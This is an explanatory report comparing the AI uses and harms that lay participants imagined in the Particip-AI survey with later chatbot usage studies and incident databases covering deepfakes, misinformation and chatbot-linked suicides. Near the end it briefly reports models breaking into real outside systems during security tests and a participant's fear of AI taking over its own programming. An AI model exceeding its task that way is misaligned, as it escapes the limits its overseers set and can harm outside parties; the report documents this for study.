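# Particip-AI: the AI uses and harms lay people anticipated, compared with what happened

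## What the survey asked and how its answers can be checked

Particip-AI is a survey method in which members of the public imagine uses of artificial intelligence (AI). They name the good and the harm that one of those uses could do, imagine that use never being developed, and then judge whether anyone should develop it. Eight researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI designed the method and first tried it on 295 people in the United States (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *Particip-AI*).

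People most likely answered the *Particip-AI* survey in the winter of 2023–24, a little over a year after the release of ChatGPT. The paper gives no date for the fieldwork, but Mun and colleagues divided their sample by age using census data that they looked up on 29 November 2023. The fieldwork must have ended before the preprint went online on 21 March 2024. They published the conference version on 16 October 2024, in the proceedings of AIES, a yearly conference on AI, ethics and society.

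Experts did most of the work of assessing AI's risks. When developers did consult the public, they tended to ask about either single outputs or broad principles. Users and paid annotators judged, for instance, which of two chatbot replies was better, and members of the public helped choose principles for a model to follow, as in a 2023 experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Developers can't learn from either exercise whether people want, for example, an AI that decides who qualifies for a government benefit. To fill this gap, Mun and colleagues focused on particular applications, which is also where the European Union's AI Act places many of its rules.

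Particip-AI's survey design borrows from several fields. Designers sometimes invent a product and ask people to reason about life with it. Computer security specialists practise threat modelling, which means listing in advance the ways an attacker or a fault could make a system cause harm. Moral philosophers pose dilemmas that force a choice between two outcomes, which in this survey were a world with the application and a world without it. Risk assessments rarely cover what people would lose or gain if a system never existed, and the researchers hoped that asking about it would challenge the assumption that a technology will arrive whatever people think of it.

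### The 25 questions

The survey first described an invented technology, Tech-X, which "can follow any instructions to generate new content", such as images, human-like language and computer code. Tech-X could hold a conversation, write stories, make illustrations and paintings, and answer "questions about almost anything". Participants then said whether such a technology should exist (Q1), how confident they were on a five-point scale (Q2), and which tasks it could assist or automate (Q3).

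Participants then answered the same questions (Q4 to Q6) about Tech-X 10, a more sophisticated version "five to ten years into the future". It follows any instruction, has "expert-level knowledge or even better", solves problems creatively, connects to the internet and other devices, and processes massive amounts of data or text within seconds.

In Q7, each person chose from their own lists the task they believed Tech-X or Tech-X 10 would change most drastically. Every later question was about that task alone. The wording of Q7 steers people towards dramatic uses rather than common ones, so someone who expected to use AI mainly for emails might still choose cancer research.

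The next nine questions asked about the effects of developing the chosen use. Participants described how it would affect individuals, named the groups it would affect most, and rated the size of the effect on an eight-point scale. They did this for benefits (Q8 to Q10), for harm from malicious or unintended use of a working system (misuse, Q11 to Q13), and for harm from a system that does its task badly (failure, Q14 to Q16). They then imagined that the application was banned or that nobody had built it, and answered the same questions about the resulting harms (Q17 to Q19) and benefits (Q20 to Q22). Finally, they said whether the application should be developed (Q23), how confident they were (Q24), and how far they thought other people would agree (Q25). The ratings for a world without the application predicted the answers to Q23 better than the ratings for a world with it.

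The researchers tied the impact scale to familiar events, so that one person's "very harmful" would sit near another's.

| Step on the scale | Comparable benefit | Comparable harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | a free meal | jaywalking |
| Second | better public transportation | theft |
| Third | saving a life | arson |
| Highest | stopping a war or curing a disease | terrorism |

The anchors help, but all the harms are offences that a person commits. They suit misuse well enough but suit failure rather badly, because a participant had to rate an honest misdiagnosis by comparing it with crimes such as theft and arson. The benefit and harm columns also don't share a unit. Saving a life is the third step for benefits, while the harm column contains no death as such, so a benefit of 6 and a harm of 6 do not cancel out.

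One of the chosen uses was "Developing medical care plans". For that use, the survey asked roughly how AI-made care plans would help individuals, what would happen if somebody abused the system or used it for an unintended purpose, what would happen if it drew up bad plans, and what patients would lose or gain if no AI ever did this work. Among other participants who wrote about medicine, one expected AI to save the cost of diagnostic tests, and another feared "incorrect or incomplete medical diagnostics" if the system failed. Imagining a world without the application, one participant pictured people suffering from ailments that worsen with time, and another pictured people going to a qualified professional instead, "which could save their life".

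### Who answered

The team recruited 300 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. It aimed for ten groups of 30, one for each combination of Prolific's five ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Mixed, Other and White) and two age bands (18 to 48, and 49 and over), and it balanced men and women within the groups. Of the 300 people, 295 replied. They took a median of 25.2 minutes, and the pay came to $9.67 an hour.

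Recruiting equal groups is sensible for collecting ideas because it brings in people whom a small random sample would barely include, but it also means that the sample does not mirror the country. White participants made up 29.8%, Black participants 21.7% and Asian participants 20.0%. Only 19 people were 65 or older. Politically, 162 participants called themselves liberal or strongly liberal and 51 conservative or strongly conservative. This skew may reflect who uses Prolific, and the recruitment did nothing to prevent it. About 59% had a bachelor's or graduate degree. Experience with AI varied more, with about a tenth never using generative AI and about a tenth using it very frequently.

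So a figure such as "10% of participants named this harm" describes only these 295 people. Even if they had been a random sample, the figure would have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

It is also uncertain whether participants wrote all the answers themselves. In a separate survey of around 800 Prolific users, reported by Stanford's business school, nearly a third admitted to using chatbots for some of their survey work. About two-thirds said they had never done so for open-ended questions, the kind Particip-AI mostly relies on. Chatbot text tends to be more uniform and more positive than what people write themselves, so if some participants pasted it in, the answers would be less varied and more hopeful than the public's views. A few of the printed replies are suspiciously polished, though some people write that way without a chatbot.

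### From free text to percentages

Most of the published numbers are counts of codes. A code is a label, such as "misinformation" or "job security", for the content of a free-text answer, and a theme is a group of related codes. One answer can have several codes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

Three of the authors read the answers of 80 participants, about a quarter of the sample. Each drafted a list of codes for the questions on uses and impacts, then they merged their lists and applied the result to those 80. OpenAI's GPT-4 coded the rest. The authors gave the model two of the hand-coded responses as examples and used the other 78 to test how well its labels matched their own. One author coded the answers about affected groups, since those were short and direct.

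The test used Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. McHugh, whose article the team relied on, explains that Cohen worried that coders who did not know the right answer would sometimes agree by guessing. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If coders agree on 80% of cases and chance would produce 50% agreement, kappa is .60.

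For the chosen use and its impacts, kappa ran from .51 (benefits of developing) to .67 (failure harms). For the affected groups it ran from .77 to .87. Mun and colleagues call the agreement moderate to substantial, which is a common reading. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, a commentary on the statistics of a laboratory test, describes a stricter scale that McHugh favoured: .40 to .59 is weak, .60 to .79 moderate, and .80 to .90 strong. On that scale, agreement is weak for the chosen uses (.59) and the benefits, and moderate for the harms. The scale was meant for clinical laboratories, where a mislabelled sample can hurt somebody, so it may be too harsh for a survey of ideas. Still, a gap of two or three points between codes is too small to support much of a conclusion.

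The agreement table has no figure for the brainstormed uses (Q3 and Q6). GPT-4 had a larger role in those questions because it also split each participant's answer into separate tasks, 1,032 for Tech-X and 992 for Tech-X 10. The closest guide is the .59 for the chosen use, because the same set of codes covers all three questions. Percentages from Q7 onward are shares of people, but those for the brainstormed uses are shares of ideas, so a person with ten ideas counts ten times.

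### What events can settle

Participants wrote down tasks that AI could do, but they didn't say how likely anyone was to use it for those tasks, or how soon, so their answers are not forecasts in the strict sense.

Participants had hardly anything to predict about Tech-X because the technology already existed, and they reported how often they used ChatGPT, Bard, DALL·E 2 and Claude. The description of Tech-X also mentioned stories, paintings and computer code, so a participant who listed story-writing was partly repeating the prompt. Such an answer shows what came to mind in early 2024 but is little evidence of foresight.

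Tech-X 10 is closer to a prediction, but it covers roughly 2029 to 2034. If nobody has built an imagined use by December 2026, that doesn't mean the person who imagined it was wrong, even though many of the abilities in the description have arrived early.

The form asked everyone for a misuse harm and a failure harm, even people who thought both far-fetched (a few wrote that they could think of none), so a common answer was easy to think of but not necessarily likely. The impact scale didn't measure likelihood either, since participants rated how bad a harm would be *if* it happened. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition of risk from the US standards agency NIST, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. Particip-AI collected ratings of size but not of probability.

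Li and colleagues did ask how likely various failures were. They gave 960 people in the United States scenarios about a fictional chatbot, based on publicly reported incidents. One could compare answers like these with observed rates. But because the researchers supplied the situations, it is harder to learn what people would have thought of unprompted, which Particip-AI is good for. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, a 2025 follow-up to Particip-AI, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues also chose the uses themselves. They had 197 people judge uses from a fixed list of ten, including an AI lawyer, an AI telemarketer and a digital medical adviser. Many people judged each use, so their verdicts are easier to compare than those in the 2024 Particip-AI study, where nearly everyone judged a different use.

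The percentage of ideas about a topic also should not be compared with the percentage of chatbot conversations about it, because people list a task once whether they expect to do it hourly or never. If education made up a tenth of the ideas and later a tenth of conversations, the match would not show that respondents had predicted usage accurately, nor would a mismatch show that they had been wrong.

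A single well-documented case is enough to show that a use or harm participants named has happened. Showing that it is common takes separate evidence, such as a survey, a measured rate or a usage study (a classification of real conversations with an AI system by topic and purpose). Often there is no such evidence, and then we can conclude only that the use or harm has happened.

The comparison can also start from events, by looking for large ones that few or none of the 295 people had named. This is the hardest part to judge fairly. The main results tables list only the most frequent codes, so a few people may have raised a topic that the tables omit. Each person also wrote about the harms of only one use, so someone who chose translation had little reason to mention faked election videos, however much they worried about them.

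## The uses people imagined and how AI is used now

For Tech-X, an AI much like the chatbots of early 2024, participants mostly listed tasks from their own lives, such as planning meals, sorting email and making pictures. For the stronger Tech-X 10, they listed more tasks related to medicine, science and public problems, and such tasks were even more common among those they chose to write about at length. The table gives shares from *Particip-AI*, first for three parts of life and then for some kinds of use.

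| Theme or kind of use | Ideas for Tech-X (1,032) | Ideas for Tech-X 10 (992) | Chosen uses (295) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal life | 45.7% | 39.2% | 29.5% |
| Work | 5.2% | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Society | 0.3% | 8.7% | 9.5% |
| Medicine | 4.9% | 10.5% | 13.9% |
| Education | 11.1% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Research | 3.0% | 8.5% | 10.5% |
| Artistic expression | 13.4% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| Translation | 8.0% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
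| Writing help | 11.5% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

Across all the themes, including some that the table leaves out, the shares total about 172% for Tech-X and 196% for the chosen uses, because one idea could have several themes. These covered its subject, the kind of help, the part of life it touched and its purpose. "Automating medical research", for example, fits both medicine and research. On average, an idea had between 1.7 and two themes.

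The first three rows, by contrast, total only 51% for Tech-X, 55% for Tech-X 10 and 50% for the chosen uses, so close to half of all ideas had no label for personal life, work or society. Someone who wrote only "translation", for example, may have been thinking of using it on holiday or at work.

Even so, the shift towards public problems is large. Three of the 1,032 ideas for Tech-X concerned society, compared with about 86 of the 992 for Tech-X 10. The descriptions people read probably explain part of this. The Tech-X description mentioned stories and paintings, and artistic uses were common. Tech-X 10's mentioned expert knowledge and massive amounts of data, and the share of ideas about data analysis roughly doubled, from 8.9% to 17.4%. The share about professional advice tripled, from 2.1% to 6.3%. One participant wanted AI to diagnose and treat mental illness because the professionals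 "often gets overwhelmed with their work".

### Personal life or business

Mun and colleagues conclude that the public wanted AI for personal life and society, while most AI development focused on business. Their survey supports the claim about the public, with some qualifications. Personal labels outnumber work labels by almost nine to one for Tech-X but by less than three to one among the chosen uses. The two categories also overlap. Automating everyday tasks counts as personal life, but the example given is "Summarizing important email content into a list", which many people would want mainly for work.

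The survey couldn't measure what industry was doing. Usage studies can help a little, though they record what people do with a product, not what its makers intended. The largest, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), followed the consumer version of ChatGPT from its launch to July 2025. The team came from Harvard and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the study analysed 1.5 million conversations, and no researcher read the messages. A model sorted the messages by topic and purpose, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

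The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Over that year, work messages grew to 3.4 times their earlier number and non-work messages to eight times theirs. More than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use came from within groups of users who had joined at the same time, so people seem to find more private uses the longer they stay.

That fits what the participants imagined, but the study covers only consumer accounts. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* that its consumer figures understate use for work and study, because they leave out its coding tool Codex and its products for companies and schools. They also leave out businesses' use of models built into their own systems, such as billing.

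People use Claude, Anthropic's rival assistant, more for work. Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 and classed 42% of those on its consumer website as personal and 12% as coursework, leaving a little under half for work. The personal share had been 35% three months earlier. Anthropic attributes the rise partly to winter holidays, when students had less coursework, and partly to an influx of casual users. In a later report, using data from spring 2026, Anthropic found that the personal share of conversations in its chat and office-assistant products was about 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends.

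Business use is easiest to see in the traffic through Anthropic's programming interface, which developers use to put Claude inside their own software. Coding is a large and growing share of that traffic. Automated customer support is also common, and the shares for sales outreach and financial market monitoring at least doubled between November 2025 and February 2026. Hardly anyone in the survey would have encountered AI in this form.

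Figures for single countries differ widely, partly because of who is in the sample. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, classed 61.1% of 37,845 Australian conversations as work-related, using a definition of work that included academic activity. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their transcripts. Persian accounted for 11.3% of the Australian conversations and Yoruba for 3.1%. These shares seem too high for a cross-section of Australians, and a small number of heavy users may explain them. The work share was 51.0% in a sample of 8,000 American conversations from the same collection.

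Ma and colleagues give a global work share of 37.3%, based on OpenAI's *Signals data* (2026), a regularly updated release on consumer use. That is higher than the 27% implied for June 2025. The shift away from work use may have stopped, or the two samples may differ in their months and methods.

So the contrast between a public that wanted personal uses and an industry that built for business is overstated, at least for chatbots. People could use the same general-purpose product to work on reports and plan meals, so nobody had to build a separate meal planner. Some uses divide almost evenly between work and personal life. In Anthropic's spring data, 42% of the conversations that produced a translation were for work and 44% were personal. The contrast is more accurate for the programming interface, where companies pay for the AI and decide what it is used for.

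### Which uses people foresaw

Shares of ideas and shares of messages aren't comparable, but the usage studies can show which of the uses participants listed became important, and which important uses they rarely mentioned.

Participants listed everyday help among the uses they imagined, and it is now a major use of AI. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and health, was the largest topic in the study by Chatterji and colleagues, at 28.3% of ChatGPT messages. One participant wanted help "planning meal ideas that meet my family's dietary needs", and around six in the evening, Claude now receives recipe requests at 2.3 times their average rate. Writing help made up another 28.1% of ChatGPT messages. The survey's example of adapting a CV to different job postings anticipated this use well, since in about two-thirds of writing requests, users ask ChatGPT to edit, translate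 or otherwise rework text they already have.

Tutoring and teaching made up 10.2% of ChatGPT messages, and education made up about a tenth of every column in the survey. The match between the two figures is a coincidence, but the participants had clearly identified a major use. Trials have produced mixed results on whether AI tutors improve learning. Translation made up 4.5% of ChatGPT messages and was the most common category in the Australian sample, at 9.1%.

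Health uses are harder to measure. Medicine was the most common subject among the chosen uses. People do ask chatbots about health, and medical questions are among the topics that make up a larger share of Claude conversations at weekends. In the Australian sample, "developing care or treatment plans" accounted for 7.6% of the work-related conversations that received an activity label. The percentage doesn't mean much given who was in that sample, but it does show that people use a chatbot for the task. Many of the medical hopes were more ambitious, involving faster research or analysis of a patient's genes, and counts of chatbot questions don't measure those.

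The printed quotations from participants contain traces of three other uses: programming, search and companionship. The main table of results has no row for any of them, but it lists only the most frequent labels.

- **Programming.** The description of Tech-X mentioned computer code, and one participant wanted to learn "how to code in different languages". How much the others overlooked depends on the product. Programming was only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, while tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations on Claude's website, with more moving to a specialised tool, Claude Code. Programmers have probably gone to the products that suit them best.

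- **Search.** Seeking information accounted for 21.3% of ChatGPT messages and was among the fastest-growing topics. In the survey, 18.0% of participants named access to information as a benefit of their chosen use, and one wrote that people need "quick and reliable answers". They valued being able to find things out, but they may not have thought of looking something up as a task to "assist or automate", which is what the question asked for.

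- **Companionship.** One participant expected AI to reduce "mental illness in lonely people". In the ChatGPT study, 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role-play, as United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* points out in arguing that most users treat the product as a tool. The newer global figures that Ma and colleagues quote put self-expression at 7.5%, a category that also includes greetings and small talk. None of these numbers covers apps built specifically for companionship, so they set no upper limit on the practice.

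Relative to how AI was later used, participants gave ordinary work the least attention. Only about 54 of the 1,032 ideas for Tech-X were labeled as work. Work made up about 27% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans in mid-2025 and a little under half of conversations on Claude's website in February 2026. The number of work messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans had more than tripled in the year to mid-2025. Some of the gap must come from how the ideas were labeled, since data analysis and writing help could be job tasks even if participants didn't say so.

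Ideas about work shifted from productivity towards replacing human labour between the two technologies. For Tech-X, 4.5% of ideas concerned workplace productivity and 0.8% concerned replacing human labour. For Tech-X 10, 2.5% concerned productivity and 4.8% replacement, and among the chosen uses the figures were 4.1% and 8.1%. One person wrote about "Replacing humans in customer interaction jobs". Anthropic's business traffic includes the same kind of work, in the automated handling of payment and billing queries, but the traffic can't show whether anyone lost a job because of it.

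### Uses that leave no chat log

Nearly a tenth of the chosen uses were meant to help society as a whole, and studies of conversations miss almost all of these. An agency that forecasts floods or allocates housing may run a model that produces no conversations, rather than chat on a consumer account. A usage study wouldn't count that model, even though a single run can affect millions of people. A low share of social uses in ChatGPT's logs would therefore be expected whether AI was helping society a lot or very little.

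Weather forecasting is one social use that has arrived. One participant chose "Predictive models that improve health and environment challenges". The phrase is vague and the participant didn't mention storms, but hurricane forecasting is one specific use that fits it well enough. In June 2025 Google DeepMind announced a partnership with the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters began to consult the company's AI predictions of storms' paths and strength alongside their usual models. Such a model can help everyone on a stretch of coast without any of them having to use it themselves.

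Other hopes are much harder to check. One participant wanted more accessible help for homeless people, another worried about slower progress against climate change, and a third described public agencies as wasteful. Finding out whether AI has reduced homelessness would require knowing which services adopted it, how many more people they housed, and what happened in similar places without it. A chatbot's ability to explain how to apply for a shelter doesn't show that fewer people are homeless. AI's effect on poverty is similarly hard to check, because poverty also depends on wages, benefits and much else that no AI system controls. The usage studies don't show whether such hopes have succeeded or failed.

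### Tech-X 10 ahead of schedule

The technology arrived sooner than the researchers expected. They placed Tech-X 10 five to ten years ahead, roughly from 2029, but the AI systems of late 2026 already match most of the description. They connect to the internet and other software, can take in very long documents within seconds, and work for long stretches without supervision. Anthropic found that people who write a blog post or article by chatting with Claude typically exchange 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt.

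"Expert-level knowledge or even better" is also a fair description of current models in many fields, though not equally in all of them. The part about following any instruction fits worst, because companies train their models to refuse some requests and the models still get others wrong. But the description included no claim about reliability, so participants had to imagine how often Tech-X 10 would fail.

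The question supplied the date, and nobody asked the participants whether they believed it, so none of this makes them poor forecasters. But it does change how to read their answers about Tech-X 10. They were writing about a distant machine, and people tend to suggest grand ideas more freely for those, yet many of the 992 ideas concern abilities that the participants could try out less than three years later. Hospitals, agencies and employers have been slower to adopt those abilities, and the description didn't mention adoption.

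People who gave numerical forecasts also expected too little of AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, both AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at prediction, thought it unlikely that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out, so those forecasters had less evidence than the researchers who estimated that Tech-X 10 was five to ten years away.

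## The harms people anticipated and the harms since documented

Participants mostly feared psychological harm and damage to society and livelihoods when they imagined somebody misusing AI, but worried more about injury and wrong answers when they imagined AI doing its job badly. Both columns below come from the same 295 people in *Particip-AI*, who each wrote about one use they had chosen.

| Theme | Misuse | Failure | Most frequent codes |
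|---|---|---|---|
| Social and psychological | 35.3% | 26.4% | manipulation, misinformation, mental harm |
| Economic | 32.5% | 33.6% | personal financial loss, wider economic disturbance |
| Safety and security | 21.7% | 7.8% | loss of privacy or data, extinction, help for criminals |
| Physical | 16.9% | 29.8% | injury and death, poor health |
| Quality and reliability | 15.9% | 24.1% | wrong output, distrust of AI |

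Manipulation explains much of the gap in the first row. Of the participants, 12.9% named it as a harm of misuse but only 1.0% as a harm of failure, since a malfunctioning system seldom manipulates anyone. The figures for misinformation (12.5% for misuse and 10.8% for failure) and mental harm (12.2% and 9.5%) differed less. More participants named injury and death for failure (23.7%) than for misuse (12.9%), and the same was true of wrong output (13.6% and 9.8%). One participant, who wanted AI to help the police, feared that a faulty system could "kill the hostages or victims instead of apprehending the suspects".

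Participants mentioned loss of privacy or data in 10.5% of misuse answers and 3.1% of failure answers, and help for criminals in 4.1% and 2.7%, respectively. They mentioned extinction in 5.8% of misuse answers (about 17 people) and 2.0% of failure answers (about six). The extinction category also included the loss of a culture, an animal species or a group of people, though one participant clearly meant the "human race eliminated by machines".

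Participants sometimes mixed misuse with failure. Nearly a tenth named wrong output as a misuse harm, and one person named theft when asked about failure. The codes count fraud as manipulation, so the 4.1% for crime probably understates how many people had scams in mind.

The harms that people named most often were not the ones they rated worst. Economic harm was the most common theme for failure and the second most common for misuse, but on the eight-point scale it averaged only 5.39 for misuse and 4.63 for failure. Physical harm averaged 6.70 for misuse and 6.28 for failure. The highest average, 7.50, went to misuse that held back progress, for example by worsening climate change or delaying science. Only about six people named such a harm, so that average is unreliable. Each person also gave a single rating to a whole answer, so someone who wrote about both lost income and death gave both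 the same score.

Severity also varied with the kind of use. Harms from uses meant to help society had an average severity of 6.51, compared with 5.75 for work uses and 4.43 for personal uses. Harms from uses in safety and policing averaged 6.91, the highest of any field.

When asked who would suffer most, participants most often answered "everyone" (16.6% for misuse, 18.0% for failure), followed by the poor (13.2% and 11.9%). The third most common answer was minorities and vulnerable people for misuse (10.8%) and patients for failure (10.2%), which fits the large number of participants who had chosen a medical use.

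### What incident databases record

Much of the evidence about real harms comes from incident databases, which collect news reports. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which somebody implicates an AI system. The public submits articles, and editors review them and group those about the same event. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025.

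The AI database's founders modelled it on aviation's safety databases. Specialist teams investigate each aviation accident, but the AI database relies mainly on journalists, who rarely learn what went wrong inside a system. Its editors began recording official responses from developers and operators in 2023, and by March 2025 only 5.8% of new incidents had one. An entry is therefore good evidence that somebody made an allegation, but weaker evidence that AI caused the harm.

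Sudden, visible events also get more news coverage. Journalists can report a fake video of a politician within hours, but they may never report a slow loss of trust or slightly worse advice to a million people. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, add that a rising incident count combines the effects of how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often each use does harm.

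The researchers' own search shows that incident counts can mislead. They searched a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, the number of entries understated the number of harms. The 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, because a few described whole populations of users or chatbots.

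### Deliberate misuse, and victims who never used the system

Within those limits, the databases support the participants' worry about misuse. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video, drawn from the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC. For each incident, two researchers coded up to two harms, who suffered them, and every failure that contributed. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, about 40%. Hallucination, in which a system presents something false as fact, contributed to 56.

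Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a deepfake (a realistic fabricated image, video or recording). An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI had found mostly non-malicious harm to direct users, so the pattern may be specific to generative AI. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may also partly reflect reporters' preference for covering deepfakes. When a report left the outcome unclear, the team assumed the worst. After a chatbot convinced a woman to have her dog put down, for example, they coded the case as though the decision had been wrong.

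Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) asked in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* whether experts had expected the harms that reached the news. They took developers' views from 37,401 mentions of risk in model cards, the documents that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and researchers' views from 967 risks that a team at MIT had gathered from 43 published frameworks. The MIT team had already sorted its risks into seven categories, and Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the developers' risks and 869 real incidents into the same seven.

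| Category | Developers' list | Researchers' list | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use and misinformation. For developers, the gap between model cards and news stories on malicious use is large enough to be convincing. However, 96% of the risk sections in the model cards were exact copies of others, and the comparison counted the copies. The evidence about researchers is weaker, because a list of possible risks needn't have the same proportions as a list of news stories, and news stories tend to leave out slow economic and environmental damage.

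Cases involving children are even more concentrated in a few kinds of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 incidents in which somebody under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. Sexualisation was the most common type, with 316 incidents, and together with sexual exploitation (131) it made up a third of the collection. Self-harm accounted for 69. The most common cause was the use of AI in ways that broke norms about what is suitable for children (398 incidents), followed by malicious use (228), though the coders agreed only moderately about causes. Of the 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, which Li and colleagues left out of their study because it gathers reports automatically and defines an incident more broadly.

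Participants tended to describe victims as poor, vulnerable or ill. The incident studies suggest that people are also at risk because somebody else can copy their face, voice or reputation, and neither wealth nor avoiding AI offers much protection against that.

### Harm by harm

People anticipated manipulation and misinformation, and both have happened. Li and colleagues found companies that lost money to deepfake impersonations of their executives, and lawyers and litigants who gave courts false information invented by a chatbot. In October 2026 the cybersecurity news site The Record reported, in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, that the Russian operators had forged documents and presented them as leaks. Some of the Russian operators' claims spread far enough that officials denied them, while the Iranian operators' AI-written comments seemed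 to attract little attention.

Political advertising is a milder case. According to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (October 2026), the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose it. Some campaigns only used AI in place of stock footage, so an undisclosed AI video isn't necessarily deceptive. Researchers also disagree about how much AI has changed political misinformation. Some argue that the hard part has always been getting people to see a falsehood, rather than making one.

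**Mental harm.** The most serious allegations concern people, many of them teenagers, who died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Families have sued, alleging that the products lacked adequate safeguards. In January 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. A settlement doesn't establish that a chatbot caused the harm. People who confide suicidal thoughts to a chatbot may already have been at high risk, and news reports can't establish what would have happened without it.

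Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the trend from published figures. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The team applied that rate to American users of all chatbots and estimated that there were about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By this measure, total harm rose, but the share of these conversations in which the chatbot responded harmfully fell from 60% to a third.

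These numbers are rough. They are based on the assumption that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT and on OpenAI's failure rates from especially challenging conversations, which probably make the totals too high. They also count bad replies, not people harmed. The team's own model gave only a 59% probability to the conclusion that use had grown while harm per conversation fell.

**Physical harm and medical error.** Typical entries in the AI Incident Database include crashes involving Tesla cars. The database also includes an incident in which a warehouse robot ruptured a can of bear spray and injured workers. A 2025 incident is fairly close to the worry one participant had about AI in policing. A weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student, who wasn't physically injured.

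The databases are a poor guide to medical harms. They include the case of a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders, which is close to the "incorrect" medical output that participants feared. But missed diagnoses are usually recorded in patients' files and rarely reach the news, and the doctor may never learn that software contributed. Only studies of patients could show how often software contributes to missed diagnoses.

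**Privacy.** Participants mostly pictured someone leaking or stealing users' data. This has happened, but the usual complaint in the generative AI incidents was that developers had collected people's data from the internet without consent to train their models. Here again, the people affected may never have used the product.

| Harm that participants named | Documented example | What remains uncertain |
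|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and fraud | Deepfakes of executives (Li and colleagues) | How common successful fraud is |
| Misinformation | Invented material in court (Li and colleagues) | Whether AI has changed political beliefs much |
| Mental harm | Suicides after long chatbot exchanges (Mengesha and colleagues) | Whether the chatbot caused them |
| Physical harm | Car crashes (Richards and colleagues) | The rate of injury per use |
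| Medical error | Dieting advice from an eating disorder helpline (Richards and colleagues) | How many patients come to harm |
| Loss of privacy | Training data taken without consent (Li and colleagues) | Which collection was unlawful |
| Extinction | None | Past incidents can't settle it |

Several of these harms had been in the news before the survey. For example, faked images of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly moved the US stock market in May 2023. Participants who named misinformation a few months later may have been recalling such news as much as predicting future harms.

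### What the survey had little chance of catching

The survey has no harm code for sexual deepfakes, although they now make up a large part of the documented harms. The incidents that Li and colleagues coded as both malicious and psychologically harmful typically involved pornography made without the knowledge of the person shown. The subject had already made international news when participants answered, after pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app in 2023 to turn ordinary photographs of girls in their classes into fake nudes.

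The lack of a code for fake nudes suggests that participants rarely raised the subject, but it doesn't prove that none did. The codes came from only 80 people's answers, so a lone answer about fake nudes could have been filed under mental harm, crime or the leftover category for anything new.

There is also no harm code for a system that exceeds its task without an attacker behind it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. At least one participant raised a similar concern, writing that not building AI to protect countries from nuclear war would avoid the risk of an AI that might "takeover its own programming". The participant gave this as a benefit of not developing the use, so the harm codes were not applied to it.

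The survey's design explains much of this. Participants wrote about the harms of a use they had proposed themselves, and people propose things they would like to have. They were unlikely to suggest an app that makes fake nude images of classmates. They could still have raised that fear under a related use such as image-making, but only about 16 of the 295 participants chose artistic expression. Also, a capable system that pursues its task too far, with nobody misusing it, fits poorly under either misuse or failure.

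### Do lay people see what experts miss?

Mun and colleagues say the harms their participants anticipated complement those on expert lists. Participants raised distrust of AI, distrust of institutions and stalled progress, which one expert survey of generative AI's social effects omitted or described in less detail. They less often mentioned environmental harm and the working conditions of people who label data for AI.

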